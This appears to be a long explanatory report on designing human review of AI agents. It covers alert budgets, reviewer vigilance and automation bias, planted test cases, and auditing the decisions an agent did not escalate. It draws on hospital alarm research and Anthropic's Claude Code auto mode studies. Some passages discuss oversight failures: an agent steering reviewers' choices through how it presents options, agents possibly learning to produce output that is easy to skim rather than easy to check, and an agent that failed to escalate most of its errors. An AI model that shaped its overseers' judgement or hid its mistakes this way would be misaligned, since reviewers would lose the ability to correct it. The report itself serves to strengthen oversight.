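An operator can start from the number of requests that people can handle and set the threshold to match, rather than choosing a threshold and then counting the requests. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring patients in intensive care, recommends agreeing an alert budget with the staff before training the model. In its example, software scores each of 20 patients six times a day. If 5% of the scores raise an alert and one alert in five is useful, staff get six alerts a day, about five of them needless. If they will accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores can raise an alert.

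Under the budget, staff would get far fewer false alarms but might also lose nearly half of the real warnings. Six alerts a day yield 1.2 useful ones if 20% are useful, while two a day yield about 0.7 if one in three is.

Stanford Hospital instead chose its threshold by balancing precision and recall. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that staff received an alert when a patient's risk score reached 65, the cutoff with the best balance in a validation study. Precision and recall were both 20% at that cutoff. The number of alerts a nurse gets on a shift also depends on how many patients the software scores and how often, so precision and recall alone aren't enough to estimate it.

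The choice of criteria can greatly change the number of escalations. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* describes a labour ward where doctors received 947 automatic pages from 64 rooms in 91 days, or one every 2.3 hours. Monitors in 34 rooms recorded readings that met a broader set of warning criteria every 9.6 minutes. Per room, that is about 27 times the rate of the pages, though nobody had verified the readings and some were probably wrong.

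Hospitals can also calculate how many extra alarms each additional catch requires. On a 24-bed ward for older patients, *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* found that adding an alarm for any single very abnormal vital sign would detect one more real event every ten days, but would set off about 14 more alarms in that time, 13 of them false. A ward could probably absorb one or two extra alarms a day. In the running example, each additional catch requires 55 extra escalations, and the total is 1,100 extra escalations a day.

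An operator whose eight reviewers can handle 448 reviews a day might plan for 400 and keep the rest in reserve. It can then rank a month of past decisions by expected loss, find the cutoff that would have sent 400 to people on a typical day, and check how many escalations that cutoff would have produced on the busiest days. Finally, it can compare the misses at that cutoff with the tolerance for each level of harm. If the agent misses too many severe decisions, the operator has too few reviewers or has given the agent too much work.

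### When there are too many requests

The operator can tighten the criteria, starting with the trigger that prevents the least harm per minute of review. A cancer service described in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* reviewed its alert rates and found many reports of pain on the day after surgery. Pain is normal then, so the service switched off alerts for certain questions for the first two or three days. Better still, the operator can remove the reason for asking. According to Motional's letter to Markey, about 90% of its driverless cars' requests to remote staff in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share fell to about 6% after the company improved how the cars change lanes and avoid obstacles.

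Escalation criteria should change only after an overload has ended. Loosening them during a blackout, for example, would leave agents to decide alone in the same conditions that led them to escalate.

A screening tier lets the agent stay cautious without sending every request to a person. Vorwerck describes a prototype that an engineer at Nuro built before auto mode existed, in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. If a similar screen checked the 1,500 daily requests in the running example, and cleared three-quarters of the unnecessary ones and, by mistake, a tenth of the warranted ones, about 434 requests would reach people, including 81 that needed a human. Eight reviewers could handle those, and they would see 11 more warranted requests than they did with the original 400. But if the screen wrongly cleared a quarter of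 the warranted requests, only about 68 of them would reach people, and the operator would have been better off with the original threshold.

Batching similar requests saves time because reviewers only have to get their bearings once. If 2 of the 6 minutes are spent recalling the refund policy, ten similar refunds reviewed together would take 42 minutes instead of an hour. The first request in the batch has to wait for the others, so batching suits work that isn't urgent.

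Slowing the agents keeps every check in place. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. An operator can do the same by capping the number of unanswered requests and starting no new tasks until reviewers catch up. This may greatly reduce output. If the cautious agent escalates 15% of its decisions and eight people review them, it can make only about 3,000 decisions a day instead of 10,000.

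The last resort is to withdraw tasks from the agent. During the blackout, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. A company that withdraws an AI agent needs a similar plan, including a list of half-finished tasks and who will take over each one. It also needs people who can still do the work, or a list of the work it is willing to leave undone.

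## Keeping human review effective

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a dangerous action. The earlier calculations assumed a known catch rate, which is the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops. Operators have to measure this rate, because it can be far lower than they expect.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and approved or refused the agent's permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

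The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, review with a 17% catch rate is worthwhile when the agent has at least a 29% chance of being wrong. With a 5% catch rate, review breaks even only when the agent is certain to be wrong.

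With this many testers, chance can't explain the low catch rate, but the setting might explain part of it. The testers had none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The experiment also can't separate testers who didn't read the command, who need fewer prompts, from those who read it but didn't recognise the danger, who need training.

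Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show how much individuals differ or whether a near miss makes people more alert. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

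The comparison with the classifier is incomplete because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a filter that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the original classifier missed most unsafe actions on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

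### What users approve, reject and interrupt

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans. A plan describes the work in terms users can compare with what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little without its context. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or personal taste, so 39% is not the rate at which users catch errors.

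Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If reviewers can change these settings, an operator who makes an agent ask too often may therefore end up with no review at all.

Experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary of the same study, that share rises to over 40% with experience, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

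These users seem to have switched from approving actions to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as small, and nobody has shown that the extra interruptions stopped the right actions. This kind of supervision suits only reversible work, because users often interrupt after the agent has acted.

### Why reviewers miss things

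Psychologists have studied lapses of attention since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

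People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed more because they were readier to answer "no", not because they were worse at seeing targets or telling them apart from other objects. A reviewer's threshold for flagging a problem likewise rises when almost every case is harmless.

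The agent's threshold affects how rare real problems are among the requests reviewers see. In the running example, the agent sends reviewers 400 requests a day, of which 70 (17.5%) need a human. The more cautious version sends 1,500, of which 90 (6%) need a human. Reviewers might therefore catch a smaller share of the problems, even if the operator hired enough people to read every request. The size of the effect could be quite different for refund requests than for pictures of tools.

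Hospital alarms show how small the share of alerts that signal real problems can be. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Drew and colleagues checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Nurses who learn to expect false alarms may respond slowly to real ones, although the study didn't measure that delay.

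Prescribing software gives doctors a similar stream of warnings. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the system may warn about an interaction the doctor already knows about and is monitoring. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

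Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, or to assume nothing is wrong because the system hasn't raised an alarm. Skill doesn't necessarily protect against it. An article in The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are too few to show how common this is among experts, but the result is a reason not to assume senior reviewers are immune.

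### When reviewers adopt the agent's view

Some escalations have no wrong answer for the reviewer to catch, as when Claude Code offers a choice between approaches. The risk is that the agent determines the reviewer's choice by how it presents the options.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advice programme for farms. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the participants didn't know its side was assigned.

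Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that people who had already taken the opposite side switched 60% of the time. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about the alternatives. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

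The assigned side had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, an estimated 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A reviewer who approves only the final result may therefore be approving a conclusion that the agent's earlier choices had largely settled.

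The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical method but not the subject. Its agent, unlike an ordinary one, also had instructions to take a side. But ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that without those instructions, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If many teams used that agent, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

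According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The agent improved the work, so the trial is not a reason to work without agents. But the agent also made the person's approval a poorer independent check, so an operator who needs independent judgement may have to get it from someone who hasn't worked on the task with the agent.

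### Losing the skill to review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, yet must still handle the rare, difficult cases. Agents add to the problem by producing plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

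Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when they train an agent, a tired reviewer who approves a fluent summary will reward fluent summaries, and the agent may learn to produce work that is easy to skim rather than easy to check. This risk follows from how developers train models on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues do not claim to have observed it.

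Evidence from medicine supports the part of the argument about lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics began using AI for some patients. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. Differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the drop.

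Other people may never acquire the skill. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored significantly worse on a test of what they had learned.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't adapt. The studies also measured people who used AI to do a task, and reviewing an agent's work might preserve more or less skill than that.

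Expertise seems to help people who keep using it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result. A manager who judged them only by how much they completed would have rewarded the people more likely to produce invalid solutions.

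### Paying for diligence

Careful review also becomes harder to reward as agents improve, a problem Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. Reviewers have to spend effort on output that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises steeply, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A company might rationally delay a better system, accept its occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

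*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a simple model of the problem. The agent is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* notices an error with probability *q*(*e*). The chance that the final result is wrong is then:

*p* × (1 − *q*(*e*))

When *p* is small, this is small whether or not the reviewer makes any effort, so the results reveal little about who was careful.

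Suppose a glance catches no errors, while a proper check catches 80% of them and takes extra effort that the reviewer values at £1. The company pays a bonus for every correct result. If the agent is wrong with probability *p*, a proper check raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.8*p*, so the bonus must be at least £1 ÷ (0.8*p*) to make the effort worthwhile. That is £12.50 if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, £125 at 1% and £1,250 at 0.1%. The company would owe the bonus on nearly every request, because the agent is nearly always right. The paper proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

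Reviewers also care about doing a good job and avoiding blame, which the model leaves out. The model still explains why a company can't rely on results alone to tell a diligent reviewer from one who approves everything.

### Planted test cases

An operator can test whether reviewers are checking carefully by adding requests that it knows are wrong. Airports do this with luggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who review agents' requests, and suggest that reviewers who miss the planted cases get a break, a different task or retraining.

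Planted cases also make it affordable to reward careful reviewing. If 2% of requests are planted and the company pays a bonus only for catching one, a reviewer with the same costs needs £62.50 per catch, which averages £1 per request. Neither figure changes as the agent improves. The operator must also check how many good requests each reviewer refuses, because otherwise reviewers could earn the bonus most easily by refusing everything.

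There is better evidence that planted cases can measure performance than that they improve it. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets once targets became rare again. An occasional planted case without feedback is a much weaker intervention.

For the team of eight that reviews 400 requests a day, eight planted requests would take 48 minutes of review time a day. After 20 working days, the team would have seen 160. If it caught 128, its true catch rate would plausibly be between 73% and 86%, which is precise enough to use in setting the threshold. A reviewer who caught 16 of 20 could have a true rate from 58% to 92%, so a month's results are too few to rank individual reviewers.

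Planted test cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes and cover each level of harm, and the system must block the planted actions even if a reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores instead of their reviews. Reviewers who learn to recognise planted cases would score well and still miss real mistakes.

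### A second automated check

An automated check has the most direct evidence of all the remedies, because the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Having people review only the actions it flags reduces their workload and makes dangerous actions less rare among the requests they see. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, as an earlier version of auto mode did. A reviewer would then see about 49 requests instead of 10,000, and almost one in five would be dangerous.

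Reviewing what the classifier allows is much less productive. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, or about 5%, so adding their refusals would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Because of automation bias, reviewers may be even less attentive when they know that software has already approved an action.

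When a mistake could be severe, the operator needs a different kind of human review rather than more of the same. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Larger decisions with better evidence

The contrast between rejected plans and rejected commands suggests asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. An agent can present a complete plan before it starts or a finished batch of changes before it publishes them. The evidence for this approach is only indirect, since nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans to see whether users noticed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The software should therefore hold the agent to the approved plan and ask for approval again if the agent departs from it.

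*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that made people think before they could use the advice, for instance by asking them to make their own decision first. Those designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least, so reviewers may resist them.

For a refund, the request could show the order, the payment history and the relevant policy line, and reveal the agent's recommendation only after the reviewer has made a provisional choice. For a choice between approaches, the agent could make the best case for each, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest, though their trial didn't test that. These steps add time to every review, so they are best kept for decisions that could do serious harm.

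### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely prevented the decline he saw in longer watches. Switching to another demanding task may not work as well as resting. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) found that people's vigilance recovered more after a rest than after a different task.

Anthropic's experiment gives operators a reason to limit the number of requests in a stint as well as its length, but it didn't test whether a break restores the catch rate. Operators can find out by comparing the share of planted cases that reviewers catch at the start of each stint, at the end, and after a break.

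Rotation can also preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also want reviewers who gain nothing from approval, whereas a developer supervising a coding agent usually wants the task finished. Both proposals address plausible causes of poor review, but no one has yet tested either with people who supervise agents.

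## Auditing the decisions the agent kept

Planted test cases measure how well people review the requests they receive, but a missed escalation never reaches a reviewer. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent investigated 60 possible frauds and escalated two of them to a person. Its own answer was wrong in both, so someone who examined only the escalations would have judged both necessary. But the researchers knew the right answer in all 60 cases, and the agent was also wrong in 19 of the 58 it kept. It therefore failed to escalate 19 of the 21 cases it got wrong, a miss rate of 90%. The researchers had chosen a balanced set of cases, so the rate in everyday work could be quite different.

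### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients with a positive result are more likely than others to get the definitive test. They call it verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
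|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But one in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans had cancer. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

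A handful of cases can change the corrected figure substantially. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the figure would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none, 100%.

Bias can also arise when researchers check positive and negative results in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a blood clot. An operator risks a similar bias if reviewers study every escalation but count a kept decision as right unless somebody complains. This can miss errors such as excessive refunds, which customers seldom complain about. Auditors should apply the same reference standard to both kinds of decision, ideally without knowing which ones the agent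 escalated.

### How hospitals find the patients they missed

Norway's trauma registry also includes seriously injured patients whom no trauma team met. Hospitals look for these patients in dispatch logs, emergency department records and diagnosis codes (Ringdal, Holm and Røise, 2025, *The Norwegian national trauma registry*). Some small hospitals go through all their admissions every week.

The search takes much more work at a large hospital. In *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital*, Nordgarden, Odland and colleagues (2018) started with 30,444 admissions to a hospital in Bergen. They filtered out patients who had been met by a trauma team, had only minor injuries or were in unlikely departments, then read the remaining 2,579 records by hand. They identified ten severely injured patients whom no trauma team had met. They could have expected to find about one by reading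 the same number of records at random. The filter missed one of the ten because the patient had the wrong discharge code, and the researchers knew about the case only because the local registry already listed it.

A later event can also point to a possible miss. In *Under-triage*, Deena Berkowitz and colleagues found that, of 125,457 patients whom nurses had placed in the two least urgent levels, the hospital later admitted 1,423. A nurse and a doctor reviewed 267 of these admissions, using only what the triage nurse could have known, and judged that 48% were triage errors. Each review took two to ten minutes. Berkowitz told Kusterbeck (2022), in *Tracking Undertriage Can Help Prevent Medical Errors*, that the usual triggers for reviewing emergency records uncover an error less than 10% of the time.

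For an agent, the equivalent trigger could be someone reversing its action within a week. This finds errors with little effort, but it can't measure the miss rate because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

In 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in Norway (24%) had no trauma team when they arrived at hospital. Ringdal and colleagues counted only hospitals that searched systematically for such patients. Of the country's 38 trauma hospitals, 28 do so, seven search less systematically and three don't search at all. A hospital that doesn't search will report few misses, so including it would make the national rate look too low.

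Even a good registry is incomplete. A check at eight hospitals found that the registry contained 92.2% of eligible patients, including everyone whom a team had met, so all the missing patients were people whom no team met. Such people make up only about a tenth of the registry, which means it may have contained little more than half of the eligible patients whom no team met. Many of the missing patients had injuries just below the usual definition of severe, and coverage is probably better at hospitals that search systematically.

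Hospitals also have to want to know how many patients they missed. *Undertriage in trauma* (Jeppesen, Cuevas-Østrem and colleagues, 2020) reported that only 19 of 37 Norwegian hospitals identified these patients. The main obstacle was a lack of time and resources, but 19 hospitals also said that their administrators had not asked for the figure or shown interest in it.

### Reviewing misses and checking compliance

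A count of misses doesn't explain them, so hospitals also review individual cases. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, the study in which 10 of 16 missed patients had met a criterion for calling the trauma team, also examined what staff knew beforehand. In eight cases, the decisive information was available before the patient arrived, and in nine, someone had told the trauma team leader about the patient. Some of the misses may therefore have been deliberate decisions not to call the team, but the records don't give the leader's reasons.

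When an audit finds a decision the agent should have escalated, the right remedy depends on the cause, which the agent's log may show. If a fixed trigger applied but the software didn't enforce it, the operator needs to fix the software. If no trigger covered the action, the operator may need to add one. If the agent was 97% confident and wrong, the operator should check its calibration on similar cases. If a warning was in a file the agent never opened, the operator should change what the agent reads before it acts.

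Organizations can fail to comply with a standard because their written criteria don't match it or because staff don't follow the criteria. When Hoås and colleagues surveyed 35 Norwegian hospitals, 34 said they followed the national criteria for calling a trauma team, but only 28 had written criteria that fully matched. Most of the differences were small, such as a limit of 28 breaths a minute instead of 29. Hoås and colleagues also cite a review in which adherence to triage protocols ranged from 21% to 93%. Twelve of the 35 hospitals surveyed didn't record which criterion had led to each call-out, and 25 didn't record who had made it, which makes compliance hard to check.

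An operator should log the facts behind each decision, the agent's confidence, the version of the rules in force and which rule applied. Software can then rerun the fixed triggers on every kept decision, rather than a sample, and list those the agent should have escalated.

Auditing the decisions an agent kept works only for actions that reach the log. Az (2024), in *Low-energy, high risk*, similarly criticizes a study of older trauma patients for leaving out people who called an ambulance but never went to hospital. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits to project files skip the permission classifier, so an operator who logs only what the classifier examined would miss them.

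### What a random sample can show

The agent in the running example keeps 9,600 decisions a day, 30 of which should have gone to a human. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know this reviews 300 randomly chosen kept decisions over a month and finds no misses. At six minutes per decision, this takes 30 hours.

If the missed share is *s*, the chance that *n* random reviews find no miss is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *s* is about 3/*n*, so 300 reviews could find no miss even if the missed share were 1%, or 96 misses a day. Since the agent makes 70 warranted escalations a day, it could be catching only 70 of the 166 decisions that need a human, or 42%.

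About 0.3% of the decisions the agent kept are actually misses, so a sample of 300 has a 39% chance of containing none. Each miss in the sample represents 32 misses a day. The estimated share of decisions caught would be 100% if the auditor found no misses, 69% with one and 52% with two, much like the corrected figures for the cancer scan. The auditor would need to review about 960 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

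Many real audits are far smaller. Southern Health's *Triage Record Audit* (2016), a form used in Canadian emergency departments, sets a sample of 10 or 20 charts twice a year. Even if reviewers found no errors in 20 charts, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

The number of known misses limits other estimates too, such as the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier on 52 overeager actions. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the Wilson interval, is:

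(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. With 600 cases and the same miss rate, it would run from about 14% to 20%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. The test also included only overeager actions that someone had noticed. If the unnoticed ones were subtler, the classifier probably misses more than 17% of overeager actions overall.

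### Sampling where misses are likely

An auditor can use the same amount of time better by reviewing a larger share of the decisions that are most likely to contain misses or in which a miss would do the most harm. Suppose an auditor has time to review 1,000 kept decisions a month and divides all kept decisions into severe actions, other actions for which the agent's confidence was just above the threshold, and everything else. The division and the results below are invented.

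| Kept decisions | Number a day | Reviewed in the month | Misses found | Estimated misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe possible harm | 100 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence just above the threshold | 600 | 300 | 13 | 26 |
| Everything else | 8,900 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9,600** | **1,000** | **15** | **27** |

To get the last column, the auditor multiplies the share of misses found in each group by the group's size. Without this reweighting, the auditor would estimate 144 misses a day from the 15 found in 1,000 reviews, about five times too many. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) makes the same point about a check of software that matches patients to clinical trials. The researchers deliberately sampled many cases in which the verdicts disagreed, so the results don't estimate how often clinicians would agree with the verdicts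 overall.

A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten severe actions and about three misses, too few to learn much about what causes misses. The reweighted estimate is also more precise. If the 30 real misses are one severe action, 26 actions near the threshold and three elsewhere, the reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 10 misses a day, compared with 17 for the random sample. A random sample would need about 2,750 reviews to be as precise.

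The advantage depends on misses being concentrated where the auditor looked. If the auditor finds no misses among 500 routine decisions, up to 0.6% of that group could still be misses, or 53 a day. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 53%, so in the worst case the design is no better than a random sample. Overconfident agents make some of their mistakes well above the threshold, which is a reason to keep reviewing routine decisions. Three months of such reviews with no misses would lower the upper limit to about 18 misses a day.

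*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) likewise recommends choosing part of an audit at random so that auditors can follow trends. The random part is the easiest to drop when auditors are busy. In a simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), an overloaded AI auditor reviewed only 65.6% of biased decisions, down from all of them, though it judged those it reviewed about as well as before. Putting the riskiest decisions first recovered most of the lost coverage. But auditors who never reach the end of such a queue learn nothing about the decisions that seemed safe.

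Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn spot checks into a way of controlling the miss rate. People review every decision below the threshold and a random fraction γ of those above it. An error found in a spot check counts as 1/γ errors, so if people check 1% of the decisions above the threshold, it counts as 100. Each error found this way raises the threshold sharply, and each error that escalation catches lowers it slightly. Over time, the miss rate approaches a target chosen in advance, and the difference between the two is at most:

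(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ *n*

Here η sets how far the threshold moves and *n* is the expected number of errors so far. The result holds even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, but it is weak when errors are rare. With γ at 1% and η at 0.001, the running example would reach 25,000 errors after a year of 250 working days, and the limit on the difference would be 4.4 percentage points. After a month the limit would be 55 points, which guarantees almost nothing. A larger η would lower the limit but move the threshold further after each error, and with a 5% target, one error found in a spot check already raises the threshold by about 9 points.

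For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues suggest limiting unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. When few decisions need a human, this test is as lenient as a limit on the missed share. Their method also assumes that the auditor is always right.

### Model graders

A language model can read far more decisions than people can, so it is useful for the large routine group. Suppose a model grades 9,600 kept decisions from across the month, including 30 misses. If it identifies 80% of the misses and wrongly flags 2% of the other decisions, it will flag 24 real misses and 191 decisions that were fine. An operator who trusted its count would report 215 misses instead of 30.

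If people check all 215 flagged decisions, which takes about 21 hours, they will find the 24 real misses among them. The operator still has to account for misses the grader overlooked. If the grader found 40 of 50 known misses in a separate test, the operator can divide 24 by 0.8 to estimate a total of 30. The grader's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which would put the total between 27 and 36. Chance variation in which decisions the operator sampled adds to the uncertainty.

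This takes much less human time than reviewing 1,000 decisions, but the known misses must resemble the unknown ones. If they came from complaints, they may be the obvious ones, which would make the grader seem more sensitive than it is. People should also check some of the decisions the grader passed. A grader built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, so a different model is safer.

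*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends setting a grader's cutoff on expert-labelled cases that include rare failures and were not used to develop the grader. The operator should retest the cutoff whenever the agent, its tools, the grading instructions or the mix of cases changes.

### Anthropic's regraded sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions also relied on a model grader, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The grader scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as serious, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate of harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

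These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Manual mode would then have 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 and auto mode would have 7.2. The comparison reverses like this whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That might happen if, for example, a blocked command can trigger a flag, because this would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto mode group. If the systems flag auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage is larger than it looks.

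The systems may also miss different kinds of harm in each mode. Auto mode sessions may contain more work, which would make a per-session comparison unfair to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags sessions in each mode, how many sessions it graded or how well the grader agreed with people. Grading a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode would remove much of the doubt about flagging.

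### Subgroups and drift

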